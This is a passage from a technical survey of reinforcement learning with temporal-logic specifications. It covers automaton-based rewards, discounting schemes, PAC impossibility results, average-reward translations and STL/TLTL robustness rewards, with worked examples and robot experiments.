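Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2022), in *An Impossibility Result in Automata-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning*, proved that for some Rabin conditions no reward defined on the same automaton is correct, whether the agent maximises discounted or average reward. The difficulty arises for a robot in a corridor with an office at each end. Each step from the corridor leads to one of the offices, and each step from an office leads back. The task is to visit at least one of the offices only finitely often. A Rabin automaton for this task only has to track the robot's location.

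A robot that always chooses office 1 and one that always chooses office 2 are both certain to satisfy the formula, so both must earn the highest possible return. The two offices are then equally good choices from the corridor, so a robot that alternates between them also earns the highest return. But that robot keeps visiting both offices forever, which fails the task. A reward that distinguished it from the other two would need more memory than the automaton has.

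Translating the Rabin automaton into a suitable nondeterministic Büchi automaton can add that memory. *Alternating Good-for-MDP Automata* (2022) notes that this translation is no longer hard.

### Limit-deterministic Büchi automata

In 2018, Hahn and colleagues replaced Rabin automata with limit-deterministic Büchi automata. In the version that most of this work uses, the automaton has an initial part and an accepting part, which contains all the accepting states and which the automaton never leaves once it enters. Within each part, the label fully determines the next state. The only free choices are ε-moves, which jump from the initial part to the accepting part without reading a label.

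For "F G a", the initial part of the automaton is a single state that loops on every label. An ε-move leads to an accepting state, where the automaton stays as long as a holds. If a fails there, the automaton moves to a trap state.

In the product MDP, each ε-move becomes an extra action that changes the automaton state and leaves the robot where it is. The robot commits to staying below 2 by taking this action at x = 1. If it takes the action at x = 3, the next label sends the automaton to the trap. The robot cannot undo this mistake during the episode, but it can learn to wait longer in the next one.

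Some nondeterministic automata are unsuitable because the agent has to choose its jumps without knowing the future, and the right choice can depend on random events that have not happened yet. Hahn and colleagues used a construction that avoids this problem, so the best policy on the product MDP also has the highest satisfaction probability in the original environment. Hasanbeig, Kroening and Abate (2023), in *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance*, also warn that some limit-deterministic constructions lack this property.

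Hasanbeig and colleagues chose these automata partly because they can be smaller than deterministic Rabin automata, whose size can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Their construction produces automata that are only singly exponential for formulas with no "until" inside an "always", and about as large as a Rabin automaton for the rest. They report that the smaller automata sped up learning and reduced the number of samples it needed.

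Their automata use a generalised Büchi condition, which requires a run to visit each of several accepting sets infinitely often. This saves automaton states, but the 2022 impossibility result also covers this condition. In the corridor, a robot that has to keep visiting both offices must remember which one comes next, either in the automaton or elsewhere.

A Büchi automaton still needs a reward that does not depend on how often accepting transitions occur. In Hahn and colleagues' method, each accepting transition has a small probability, 1 − ζ, of ending the run in a "win" state, and the agent maximises its probability of winning. A run with infinitely many accepting transitions eventually wins, however far apart they are, while a run with only k of them wins with probability 1 − ζᵏ. For k = 20, this probability is 88% at ζ = 0.9 but only 18% at ζ = 0.99.

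Hahn and colleagues proved that if ζ is above some threshold, every policy with the highest probability of winning also has the highest satisfaction probability. If some policy is certain to satisfy the formula, any ζ between 0 and 1 works in theory. In practice, the learner may fail to distinguish good policies from bad ones. They tested this in an environment where the robot chooses once between two chains of states. One chain had accepting transitions throughout but led to a place where the robot could never satisfy the formula, while the other had none on the way but led to a place where it would. With low values of ζ and 20,000 episodes, Q-learning rated the two equally good. It picked the right one reliably only when ζ was closer to 1.

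### Rewards and discounts that depend on the state

The lottery has no discounting, and Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, point out that Q-learning can then settle on wrong values. If every estimate starts at 1, for example, the updates never lower any of them. Their own scheme pays the agent in accepting states and uses two discount factors. In a simplified form, both depend on one small number r:

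| State in the product MDP | Reward | Discount on all later rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting | r | 1 − r |
| Any other | 0 | 1 − r² |

The agent's return is the sum of its rewards, each multiplied by the discount factors of all the states before it. An agent that is always in accepting states earns r + (1 − r)r + (1 − r)²r + … = 1, the highest possible return.

Suppose a policy starts in an accepting state and returns to one every tenth step. It satisfies the task with certainty. Between two visits it passes through nine other states, so its return V satisfies

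V = r + (1 − r)(1 − r²)⁹ V, which gives V = r / (1 − (1 − r)(1 − r²)⁹).

This is about 0.56 for r = 0.1 and about 0.92 for r = 0.01. A second policy visits 20 accepting states in a row and then never reaches another. It always fails the task, and its return is 1 − (1 − r)²⁰.

| r | Return of the policy that always succeeds | Return of the policy that always fails | Visits the successful policy needs to collect half its return |
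|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.88 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.18 | 64 |
| 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 687 |

With r = 0.1, the agent prefers the policy that always fails. As r shrinks, the two policies' returns approach their probabilities of satisfying the formula, 1 and 0. Bozkurt and colleagues proved that every policy's return approaches its satisfaction probability in this way, and that once the discount factors are close enough to 1, the policy with the highest return also has the highest satisfaction probability. The reward and the formula are therefore equivalent in the limit, but a particular r may be too large for the policy with the highest return to be the one most likely to satisfy the formula.

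The proof requires the discount to approach 1 faster in non-accepting states than in accepting states, and r² ensures this. If the discount were 1 − r everywhere, the successful policy's return would approach 0.1 as r shrank, because the policy visits an accepting state on only one step in ten.

A small r also slows learning. With r = 0.001, the successful policy needs 687 visits, or nearly 7,000 steps, to collect half its return, so the estimate for a good early decision takes a long time to reflect that it was good.

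Bozkurt and colleagues tested the scheme on two grids where the robot slipped sideways on 20% of its moves. They used discount factors of 0.99 in accepting states and 0.99999 elsewhere, and trained for 100,000 episodes. In one task, the robot had to reach and stay in a safe cell without entering an unsafe one. It learned to take a route that was almost certain to succeed instead of the shortest one, which carried a 20% risk. In the other task, the robot had to keep checking on a baby and returning to its charger, and to fetch an adult if the baby woke up. The automaton had 47 states and the product MDP had 940. The robot learned a suitable route for each stage of the task. A later method reuses the scheme for formulas with time limits.

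### What no finite sample can settle

The right value of r or ζ depends on the environment's transition probabilities, which the agent does not know. In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues see this as the main drawback of the lottery, and note that in practice people pick a large default value for ζ. They also proved that for the simple task "eventually reach b", no reward machine with a fixed discount factor works for all transition probabilities. If the goal takes long enough to reach, discounting shrinks its reward until a worse policy earns more.

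A better reward scheme would not remove the underlying difficulty. The standard guarantee for a learning algorithm is that it is probably approximately correct (PAC). The user chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ, and with probability at least 1 − δ the algorithm must return a policy whose value is within ε of the best. The number of samples it needs may grow only polynomially with the number of states and actions, 1/ε and 1/δ, and the same bound must hold in every environment of that size. Algorithms with this guarantee exist for discounted rewards.

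Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, proved that an LTL formula has a probably approximately correct (PAC) learning algorithm if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to settle whether a trace satisfies it. The formula "a holds now and at the next step" meets this condition, but "eventually a" and "always a" do not.

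The argument uses two nearly identical environments. In each, the agent starts in a state with two actions, left and right, and must eventually reach a goal. In the first environment, left leads to the goal with probability p, right leads to a dead end with probability p, and otherwise the agent stays where it is. The second environment swaps the two actions. Always choosing the correct action reaches the goal with probability 1, however small p is.

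Until the agent has seen at least one move out of the waiting state, its data are equally likely in both environments, and it can only guess. The probability that N samples contain no such move is at least (1 − p)ᴺ. To keep the failure probability below δ, the agent therefore needs at least

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

samples. For δ = 0.1, that is 16 samples if p = 0.1, about 1,600 if p = 0.001, and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since p can be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of samples is enough for every environment.

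Discounted rewards avoid this problem because they give little weight to late success. With p = 0.001, γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 at the goal, the correct action is worth only about 0.01, so the wrong one is nearly optimal, even though the correct action is certain to satisfy the formula and the wrong one is certain to violate it.

The proof extends to every formula that cannot always be decided within a fixed number of steps. Each such formula has a trace that satisfies it by repeating a pattern forever, although after any number of repetitions a different continuation would violate it, or a trace for which satisfaction and violation are swapped. Yang and colleagues use the repeated pattern to build the waiting state.

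They also ran several existing algorithms, including those of Sadigh, Hahn and Bozkurt, on the two-action environment and a second test case. In the two-action environment, they varied p from 0.1 to 0.001. As p fell, the number of samples Bozkurt's algorithm needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply, and the other algorithms showed the same pattern.

Alur and colleagues independently reached a similar result for safety formulas, and give an example in which a tiny error in the estimated probabilities reverses the best decision. A robot can stay where it is, which is safe, or make a move that always ends in disaster. Suppose its estimates are off by δ, so that staying appears to carry a risk of δ at every step and the move appears to lead to permanent safety with probability δ. On these estimates, staying for ever is certain to end in disaster, so the robot moves. This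 reduces its true probability of staying safe from 1 to 0, however small δ is. More trials cannot rule out such an error, because no finite number of them can distinguish a risk of zero from a sufficiently small one.

### Shorter horizons and extra assumptions

These results rule out a guarantee for every environment and every formula, so researchers have looked for narrower ones. The simplest way to get one is to put a time limit on the task. If the robot on the line has six steps to visit A and then C, six positions are always enough to determine whether it succeeds, so a PAC algorithm exists by the theorem of Yang and colleagues. Such formulas are long in plain LTL, where "a holds for 100 steps" needs a hundred separate conditions. Languages with built-in time limits can express them more compactly.

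A designer can also supply information about the environment. If the agent knows that every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.001, it can work out how many samples it needs in the two-action example. Yang and colleagues cite one algorithm that uses such a minimum and another that requires knowing how long the environment takes to settle into a steady state. These numbers are often unavailable for a real robot. Yang and colleagues also describe an algorithm with a weaker guarantee, which runs for a set time and returns a policy with a bound on how far it is from optimal. That bound can be too loose to be useful.

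Another option is to accept a different objective. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) describes the schemes of Hahn, Hasanbeig and others as stand-ins for LTL that match the formula only in a limit that no setting reaches. It shows that an objective is PAC-learnable if a long enough finite run determines its value to any desired accuracy. The return of Bozkurt and colleagues has this property for a fixed r, because later rewards count for less and less. A learner can therefore guarantee a return close to the best for that r, but its probability of satisfying the formula may still be far from the best if r is too large.

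### Translation to average reward

For a task that never ends, an agent can maximise its average reward per step over the long run, which counts a late success as much as an early one. Alur and colleagues showed that, under this objective, no reward machine that reads only the labels can capture "b infinitely often" for every environment, because an average depends on how frequently b occurs. They left open whether a machine could do so if it also read the environment's states and actions.

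*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proved that a reward machine can translate ω-regular objectives into long-run average rewards. The paper first shows why the machine needs memory, using the example of a car that must visit a petrol station exactly once. With an ordinary reward function, a car that makes one visit and then stays at home has the same long-run average as a car that never leaves home. A reward machine that counts visits can give a reward of 1 on every step while the count is exactly one, and 0 otherwise, so only a car that makes a single visit has an average of 1.

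The general construction starts from a Rabin automaton and adds memory to it. It finds sets of states in the product MDP, with one fixed action for each state, in which the agent can stay forever and is certain to satisfy the acceptance condition. The machine gives a reward of 1 per step while the agent keeps to such a set. Because the reward is for steps and not for visits to accepting states, the agent gets as much for going round the two offices slowly as for going round them quickly. Each state has only one fixed action because a looser set could include loops that never reach an accepting state, and the agent would be rewarded for those too.

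The construction does not require knowing the transition probabilities, so there is no r or ζ to choose. Every policy with the highest average reward also has the highest satisfaction probability. The learning algorithm solves a series of discounted problems with discount factors that approach 1. It converges to an optimal policy, but no one can know in advance how long this will take, which is consistent with the theorem of Yang and colleagues.

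*Translating Omega-Regular Specifications to Average Objectives for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2022) uses average rewards for agents that learn in one unbroken run, without resets to a starting state. On the paper's benchmarks, this worked better than competing methods that use discounted rewards. The method assumes that the agent can get from any state of the environment to any other, so it does not cover a robot that can damage itself beyond repair.

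## Robustness as the reward for a whole episode

An automaton that rewards only acceptance gives T2 and T3 the same reward, zero, because the labels it reads leave out all distances. Donzé and Maler's *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* describes the same loss of information for a single inequality, x ≤ c, where a yes/no answer doesn't distinguish a value just above c from one far above it. This matters for physical systems, whose signals are noisy and whose thresholds are often guesses.

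Robustness, which keeps the distances, comes from research on testing such systems. In *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, Fainekos and Pappas (2009) discuss the requirement that whenever a signal drops below −10, it must rise above 10 within two time units. One signal can meet this requirement comfortably while another meets it so narrowly that a little noise makes it fail. Fainekos and Pappas defined robustness to tell such signals apart, first for finite sequences of timed samples and then for continuous signals. Donzé and Maler restated it for STL.

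### The rules

The calculation starts with a margin for each predicate. A predicate of the form f(s) < c has the margin c − f(s), so "x < 2" has the margin 2 − x, and "x > 8" has x − 8. If ρ(φ, t) is the robustness of φ from time t to the end of the trajectory, the rules for combining the margins are:

| Formula | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|
| f(s) < c | c − f(s) for the state at time t |
| not φ | −ρ(φ, t) |
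| φ and ψ | The smaller of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| φ or ψ | The larger of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| X φ | ρ(φ, t + 1) |
| G φ | The smallest ρ(φ, t′) for any t′ from t onwards |
| F φ | The largest ρ(φ, t′) for any t′ from t onwards |
| φ U ψ | The largest value, for any t′ from t onwards, of min(ρ(ψ, t′), smallest ρ(φ, t″) with t ≤ t″ < t′) |

The robustness score of an "always" formula is the score at its worst moment, because "always" works like an "and" across moments. For "eventually", which works like an "or", it is the score at the best moment. In STL, the time interval on an operator limits which moments count.

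The score for "φ until ψ" is computed by treating each moment t′ in turn as the one when ψ comes true. Each t′ gives a value, the smaller of ψ's margin at t′ and φ's worst margin before t′, and the score is the largest of these values. For example, "(not c) U a" requires the robot to stay out of C until it reaches A. On T3 (5, 7, 9, 7, 5, 3), if t′ is the last position, x = 3, the margin of a is −1. The margin of "not c" is 8 − x, and its worst earlier value is also −1, at x = 9. This t′ therefore gives −1, and every other choice gives −3 or less. The score is −1 because the robot went one unit into C without having reached A and finished one unit short of A.

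### Scoring the three trajectories

The robot's full task is F(a and F c) and G s, where a is x < 2, c is x > 8 and s is x < 10. The calculation starts with F c at each position, then moves to a and F c, then the outer F, and finally the safety rule G s. As before, the operators include the final position.

For T1:

| Position | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: 2 − x | −3 | −1 | 1 | −2 | −5 | −7 |
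| c: x − 8 | −3 | −5 | −7 | −4 | −1 | 1 |
| F c: largest c from here on | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a and F c: smaller of the two | −3 | −1 | 1 | −2 | −5 | −7 |
| s: 10 − x | 5 | 7 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 1 |

The largest value of "a and F c" is 1, at x = 1. The smallest value of s is also 1, at x = 9. T1's score is the smaller of these two values, which is **1**.

For T2:

| Position | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 7.5 |
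|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: 2 − x | −3 | −1 | 1 | −2 | −5 | −5.5 |
| c: x − 8 | −3 | −5 | −7 | −4 | −1 | −0.5 |
| F c: largest c from here on | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| a and F c: smaller of the two | −3 | −1 | −0.5 | −2 | −5 | −5.5 |
| s: 10 − x | 5 | 7 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 2.5 |

The largest value of "a and F c" is −0.5 and the smallest value of s is 2.5, so T2 scores **−0.5**.

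For T3:

| Position | 5 | 7 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: 2 − x | −3 | −5 | −7 | −5 | −3 | −1 |
| c: x − 8 | −3 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −3 | −5 |
| F c: largest c from here on | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −3 | −5 |
| a and F c: smaller of the two | −3 | −5 | −7 | −5 | −3 | −5 |
| s: 10 − x | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |

The largest value of "a and F c" is −3 and the smallest value of s is 1, so T3 scores **−3**. The robot comes within one unit of A at the end, but it has no time left to return to C, so the value of "a and F c" there is −5.

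Robustness thus ranks T2 above T3. It also distinguishes T2 from the run 5, 3, 1, 3, 3, 3, which has the same labels but scores −3.

### What the number guarantees

Fainekos and Pappas proved that the score is sound, meaning that a positive score always indicates that the formula is satisfied and a negative score that it is violated. A score of 0 can go with either result, because the distance to the edge of a region does not show whether the edge belongs to the region. If T2 ended at exactly x = 8, it would score 0 and fail, because c requires x to be greater than 8. If the formula used "x ≥ 8" instead, T2 would still score 0 but would succeed.

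If every position in a trajectory shifts by less than the absolute value of the trajectory's score, the verdict stays the same. For example, if each position in T1 shifts by less than 1, the robot still gets below 2, then above 8, and stays below 10. If each position in T2 shifts by less than 0.5, the run still fails.

The score can be smaller than the true safe distance, but never larger. Fainekos and Pappas give the example of a signal that stays at 0 and must always be between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1. Each condition has a margin of 1, so the score is 1, although the signal would have to move by 2 to violate both conditions at the same time.

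These distances measure position but not timing. T1 scores 1 even though it reaches C on its last step and would have failed if delayed by one step. A run that reached x = 9 two steps earlier and stayed there would get the same score. Donzé and Maler therefore defined a separate time robustness, which measures how far events can shift earlier or later without changing the verdict. Most work on learning bases its rewards only on the spatial margins.

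### A logic designed for the score

Li and colleagues designed TLTL so that software could produce such a reward for a robot. They wanted a logic that used predicates, applied to finite trajectories, made time bounds optional and measured satisfaction on a continuous scale. STL had a continuous measure but required time bounds, and LTLf had no such measure.

They also added an operator for sequences. "φ then ψ" means that ψ holds at some moment and φ held at least once before it. Its robustness follows the rule for "until", with the inner minimum replaced by a maximum, because φ needs to hold at only one earlier moment rather than at all of them.

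*A Policy Search Method For Temporal Logic Specified Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2017), a follow-up from the same group, shows how the score, unlike a yes/no test, distinguishes among successes. In its example, the task is to get between 5 and 10 at some point. Of two states in that range, the one nearer the centre has a margin of 2 and the other a margin of 1. The score is the higher margin, so a learner that has already succeeded can still raise its reward by moving deeper into the region.

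### One reward per episode

The robustness score depends on the whole trajectory, so Li and colleagues gave it as a reward once, at the end of the episode. This reward is not Markovian, so it does not suit Q-learning. They instead used relative entropy policy search (REPS), whose episode-based form compares complete trajectories and never estimates the value of a single state. Later methods compute versions of the score at every step.

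In each round, the robot runs a batch of trajectories with random variations in its actions. The program scores each one and gives it a weight proportional to

exp(R / η),

where R is its robustness. It then refits the policy to the weighted average of what the robot tried. A small η concentrates the weight on the best trajectories. The algorithm chooses η so that the new distribution of trajectories stays within a set distance of the old one, which keeps the robot near behaviour it has already tried and makes it less likely to settle too early on a poor policy.

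Suppose a batch contains only T2 and T3, and η = 1. Robustness gives them weights of exp(−0.5) ≈ 0.61 and exp(−3) ≈ 0.05, or 92% and 8% of the total. T2 begins with a move of −2 and T3 with a move of +2, so if the policy is a planned move for each step, its new first move is about −1.7, towards A. With the acceptance reward, both runs get zero reward and equal weight, so the new first move is 0 and the robot learns nothing from the batch.

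In the experiments, the policy drew each action from a normal distribution whose mean was a linear function of the state, with a fixed slope and a learned offset. Each time step had its own offset and spread. The action could therefore depend on the time, but not on whether the robot had reached A before turning round.

Each trajectory also has a single weight for all its steps. If a run starts well and ends badly, the good early moves lose influence along with the bad late ones. The step-based form of REPS reduces this problem by reweighting at each step according to the reward still to come. Robustness is not a sum of rewards over steps, so Li and colleagues could use that form only with the other rewards they tested.

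### The simulated arm

The first tests used a simulated three-joint arm that moved in a plane, with random noise in its joint speeds. In one task, the arm's tip had to reach a goal and stay there while avoiding two obstacles. The formula combined "F G (distance to goal < 0.2)" with a requirement that the tip always stay outside both obstacles.

On a finite trajectory, the goal part of this score reduces to 0.2 minus the final distance to the goal. The minimum margin from any moment onwards cannot exceed the final margin, because it includes that margin, and the minimum from the final moment equals it. An arm that arrives at the last moment therefore scores as well on this part as one that arrives early and waits. This is the numerical counterpart of De Giacomo and Vardi's result for "F G φ" on finite traces.

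The other task had three obstacles and required the tip to visit three goals in a fixed order without returning to any of them. The formula combined "then" for the sequence, "until" to prevent early visits, and "always, if at a goal, then from the next step on never at that goal" to prevent returns. Read literally, the last part lets the tip spend only one time step in each goal region, which is stricter than the ban on returning that the researchers describe.

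Li and colleagues compared robustness with two kinds of hand-written reward:

| Reward | One goal | Three ordered goals |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete | 5 at the goal, −2 in an obstacle, otherwise 0 | 5 for the right order, −5 for the wrong order, −2 in an obstacle, otherwise 0 |
| Distance-based | Higher near the goal and far from obstacles | Higher near the next goal and far from the other goals and obstacles |
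| Robustness | Computed from the formula | Computed from the formula |

For the ordered task, the hand-written rewards needed an extra record of which goals the arm had already visited. Li and colleagues chose the coefficients of the distance-based rewards by grid search and reported the best result. They trained on the hand-written rewards with both forms of REPS and on robustness with the episode-based form, using four random seeds in each case.

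The one-goal task used 200-step episodes and 200 rounds of training, while the ordered task used 500-step episodes and 500 rounds. The full paper gives the batch size as 30 trajectories in its text but 20 in the caption of its learning curves, and the 2017 conference version gives only 20. Training on the ordered task therefore took either 10,000 or 15,000 episodes per seed.

Robustness gave the fastest learning and the best final result on both tasks, though the tuned distance-based reward did about as well on the one-goal task. Robustness had a considerable lead on the ordered task, where the discrete reward was too sparse for the arm to learn a useful policy. Step-based REPS only slightly improved the results of the hand-written rewards.

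The comparison favours robustness because Li and colleagues measured every policy by its average robustness, and only one of the rewards trained the arm to maximise that number. They chose this measure because returns from different rewards are on different scales and a positive robustness score guarantees success. But an arm trained on distances could complete the task with small margins and still score lower. Li and colleagues did not report how often each policy satisfied the formula, so the simulations show an advantage in margin, but the difference in success rates is unknown.

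### Toast

The test on a physical robot did count successes. A Baxter, a two-armed industrial robot, had to put a slice of bread into a toaster, learning both how to reach the slot and when to let go. The policy received 21 numbers, including the angles and speeds of seven joints and the gripper's position, and controlled the joint speeds and the gripper.

The formula required the robot

- never to hit the table or the toaster;
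- to reach the slot eventually;
- to keep the gripper closed until it reached the slot;
- to keep the gripper open from the next step on.

Software turns such a formula into nested minimums and maximums, which are easy to get wrong by hand. In the expression that Li and colleagues printed for this task, the collision part takes the larger of the margins for the table and the toaster, but their rules require the smaller. Under the printed expression, a robot that hit the table would still have a positive margin on this part as long as it missed the toaster.

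For comparison, they wrote a reward that favoured being close to the slot and far from the toaster, with the gripper closed until the hand came within 3 centimetres of the slot and open afterwards. They tuned its three coefficients by hand because an exhaustive search on a physical robot would have taken too long. The formula also needed some manual work. The gripper's position ran from 0 to 100, so they rescaled its margins to match the others so that no part of the task would dominate.

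Each policy trained for 80 rounds of 10 trajectories, and each trajectory took about six seconds, so the robot moved for about 80 minutes per policy. The researchers removed the toaster during training and let the arm pass through the space where it would have been, with a penalty that grew as the arm went deeper. They found that this helped learning more than ending the episode at first contact.

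The policy trained on robustness succeeded in all 10 test trials. The policy trained on the hand-made reward failed to learn the task because it did not learn when to open the gripper. Under the robustness-trained policy, the arm quivered slightly because the formula did not limit the effort in its joints.

Li and colleagues explain the difference by how the two rewards combine the parts of the task. The hand-made reward adds them up, so with poorly chosen coefficients the robot can gain more by getting closer to the slot than by fixing its grip. Robustness depends on whichever part currently limits the score, so the learner has to improve that part first. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment compared only one formula with one hand-made reward, and more tuning might have found coefficients that worked.

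### Later tests

Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani (2020) used the TLTL reward as a baseline in *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks*. They reported that their own method, which adds a record of completed subtasks to the state, substantially outperformed it on tasks that need memory. They point out that robustness is calculated from the whole trajectory, using the best moment for each subtask, while the policy has to act without knowing which subtasks count as done. The group behind TLTL later added an automaton to record completed subtasks.

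*Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* (2021) tested the reward on longer and longer sequences of goals in a building with 16 rooms. The reward performed poorly, which the paper attributes to most of the tasks requiring memory. This version used one neural network per task, without the separate settings for each time step that Li and colleagues had used, so the robot could not even use the elapsed time to judge which part of the task it should be on.

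Even with memory, a policy can learn poorly if its only reward is a single number at the end of the episode. In *TGPO*, Meng, Chen and Fan (2025) trained a simulated point robot on ten STL tasks with proximal policy optimisation, a standard algorithm that learns from individual steps. The policy received the time and flags for its progress. With the robustness score as its only reward, it succeeded in 11.7% of tests, compared with 89.0% for their full method, which adds rewards along the way.

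Meng and colleagues also lengthened some of the simpler tasks from 100 steps to as many as 1,000. Step-based learners that had done well on short episodes, including one with a recurrent network for memory, became much less successful. The cross-entropy method, which like REPS compares whole episodes and adjusts the policy towards the best ones, kept its success rate using only the final score.

*Learning Robot Policies from Sparse Success Signals* (Zheng, Vasile and colleagues, 2026) replaces the minimums and maximums with smooth approximations and calculates, through a simulator, how a small change in each action would change the final score. This identifies which actions to adjust in a failed run and in which direction, which is more information than a single weight for the whole trajectory. The method trains 64 policies at once. They share improvements, but training pushes them apart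 so that they try different behaviours.

One of their tasks resembles the robot on the line, with deadlines added. A small drone had to hover in one region for 0.6 seconds, enter a second region within the next 2 seconds, and then return home, without entering the second region early. The method succeeded in 87.7% of tests on average over six training runs. Two standard algorithms, proximal policy optimisation and soft actor-critic, never succeeded, even with dense rewards that the researchers had refined with a coding model.

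Zheng and colleagues also ran their algorithm with a dense reward instead of robustness, and it succeeded in 45.2% of tests. With robustness but only one policy instead of 64, it never succeeded. The reward therefore accounts for part of the improvement, and the search over many policies was just as necessary. Unlike the method that trained the Baxter, their algorithm needs a simulator accurate enough to show how each action affects the outcome. On a task where the drone had to hit a ball into a target, the algorithm succeeded in 11.3% of simulated tests. After they retrained it for the physical drone and a stricter target, only one of 60 real attempts counted as a success.

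## Giving robustness rewards at every step

A robustness score for a whole episode does not suit Q-learning, which needs a Markovian reward at each step and adds these rewards up. Aksaray, Jones and colleagues (2016), in *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, stored a stretch of recent history in the state and replaced the outermost minimum or maximum with a sum. Most later methods also give a reward at every step but aim for a kind of memory that needs fewer computing resources.

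### Windows of recent states

The method accepts STL formulas whose outermost operator is "eventually" or "always" with a time limit. The part inside it, φ, may contain one more layer of temporal operators. Aksaray and colleagues give the example of a robot that must visit regions A and B every 3 minutes during a 10-minute mission:

G[0,7] (F[0,3] A and F[0,3] B).

How much history the agent needs depends on the horizon of φ, which is how far ahead an observer must look to decide whether φ holds. A predicate has a horizon of 0. An operator with the interval [a, b] adds b to the horizon of what it contains, and "and" and "or" take the larger of their two parts. Here the horizon of φ is 3 minutes. With a time step of Δt, the window length is

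τ = ⌈horizon of φ / Δt⌉ + 1,

where the brackets mean rounding up. One-minute steps give τ = 4. The state of the new model, called a τ-MDP, is the list of the last τ environment states. After each step the oldest entry drops out and the newest one joins. A window is just long enough to compute the robustness of φ, so the agent can receive a reward at every step once the first window is full. If φ has no temporal operators, τ is 1 and the state stays as it was.

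The robot on the line has the task F(a and F c) and G s, which the method does not accept because an "and" joins two temporal formulas at the top. Without the safety rule, and with time limits, the task becomes F[0,2] (a and F[0,3] c). The robot must reach A within two steps and C within three steps after that. The horizon of φ is 3, so τ is again 4, and six positions contain three windows:

| Trajectory | Robustness of φ on the first window | Second window | Third window | Largest |
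|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | −3 (5, 3, 1, 4) | −1 (3, 1, 4, 7) | 1 (1, 4, 7, 9) | 1 |
| T2 | −3 (5, 3, 1, 4) | −1 (3, 1, 4, 7) | −0.5 (1, 4, 7, 7.5) | −0.5 |
| T3 | −3 (5, 7, 9, 7) | −5 (7, 9, 7, 5) | −7 (9, 7, 5, 3) | −3 |

The largest value in each row is the robustness of the whole trajectory. These scores are the same as before, but the agent now receives the parts as they arise.

### A sum in place of a maximum

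Q-learning adds rewards up, and the score needs their maximum. Aksaray and colleagues used a standard approximation called log-sum-exp. For n numbers and a constant β > 0,

max(x₁, …, xₙ) ≤ (1/β) log(exp(βx₁) + … + exp(βxₙ)) ≤ max(x₁, …, xₙ) + (1/β) log n.

With β = 1, the approximation turns T2's score of −0.5 into 0.02, which would count as a success. With β = 5, it gives −0.48. A similar formula with minus signs approximates a minimum.

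They then dropped the logarithm and the factor 1/β, which leaves a plain sum. If ρ is the robustness of φ on the current window, the reward at each step is

- exp(βρ) when the outermost operator is "eventually";
- −exp(−βρ) when it is "always".

A second version, meant to maximize the probability of satisfying φ, replaces ρ with 1 if the window satisfies φ and with 0 if it does not.

If T is the last time step, there are T − τ + 2 windows. The paper's theorem states that the learned policy's expected robustness (or its satisfaction probability, in the second version) is within

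(1/β) log(T − τ + 2)

of the best possible. For 100 windows and β = 50, this is about 0.09. A larger β tightens the bound but also inflates the rewards, which slows Q-learning. At β = 50, a window with a robustness of 1.5 already earns about 4 × 10³².

The proof has a gap. It removes the logarithm from inside an expected value on the grounds that the logarithm is increasing. This step is valid if a policy always produces the same trajectory, but if trajectories vary by chance, the policy with the highest expected sum may not have the highest expected logarithm of the sum.

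Suppose a robot must always avoid a forbidden zone and can choose between two routes. The first route always crosses the zone for one step. The second avoids the zone 80% of the time, but otherwise the robot gets stuck in it for ten steps. In the second version of the reward, with β = 50, the penalty is 1 for each step in the zone and almost 0 for every other step. The expected penalty is 1 on the first route and 2 on the second, so the agent takes the first route, which never satisfies the formula, although the second satisfies it 80% of the time. The theorem allows a gap of 0.09 over 100 windows, but here the gap is 0.8. Raising β does not close it, because the sum depends on the number of violations, while satisfying the formula depends only on whether any occur.

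### Margins against probabilities

Aksaray and colleagues compared their two versions on small grids. The robot could move to any of the eight neighbouring cells or stay, and it ended up in the chosen cell 93% of the time. One task was to reach a corner region of a 36-cell grid within 7 steps. The other was to keep visiting two cells of a 16-cell grid, each within every 2 steps. They trained for 1,700 episodes on the first task and 2,000 on the second, with β = 50.

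| Task | Reward based on | Runs that satisfied the formula | Average robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the corner | Satisfaction | 99.9% | 0.523 |
| Reach the corner | Robustness | 100% | 1.497 |
| Patrol two cells | Satisfaction | 73.2% | 0.084 |
| Patrol two cells | Robustness | 93.6% | 0.422 |

On the patrol task, the agent trained on robustness rewards satisfied the formula more often than the agent trained on yes/no rewards. The paper attributes this to partial credit. A robot that almost alternates between the two cells earns more robustness than one that wanders, which gives the learner a direction to improve in. With yes/no rewards, the learner searches at random until it happens to succeed.

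The experiment does not show how much of the gap would have remained with longer training. The learning rate shrank by 5% after every episode and was below 0.0001 by episode 200, so an agent that found its first successes late could hardly learn from them. The convergence theorem that the paper relies on also requires the learning rates to add up to infinity, but under this schedule their sum is finite.

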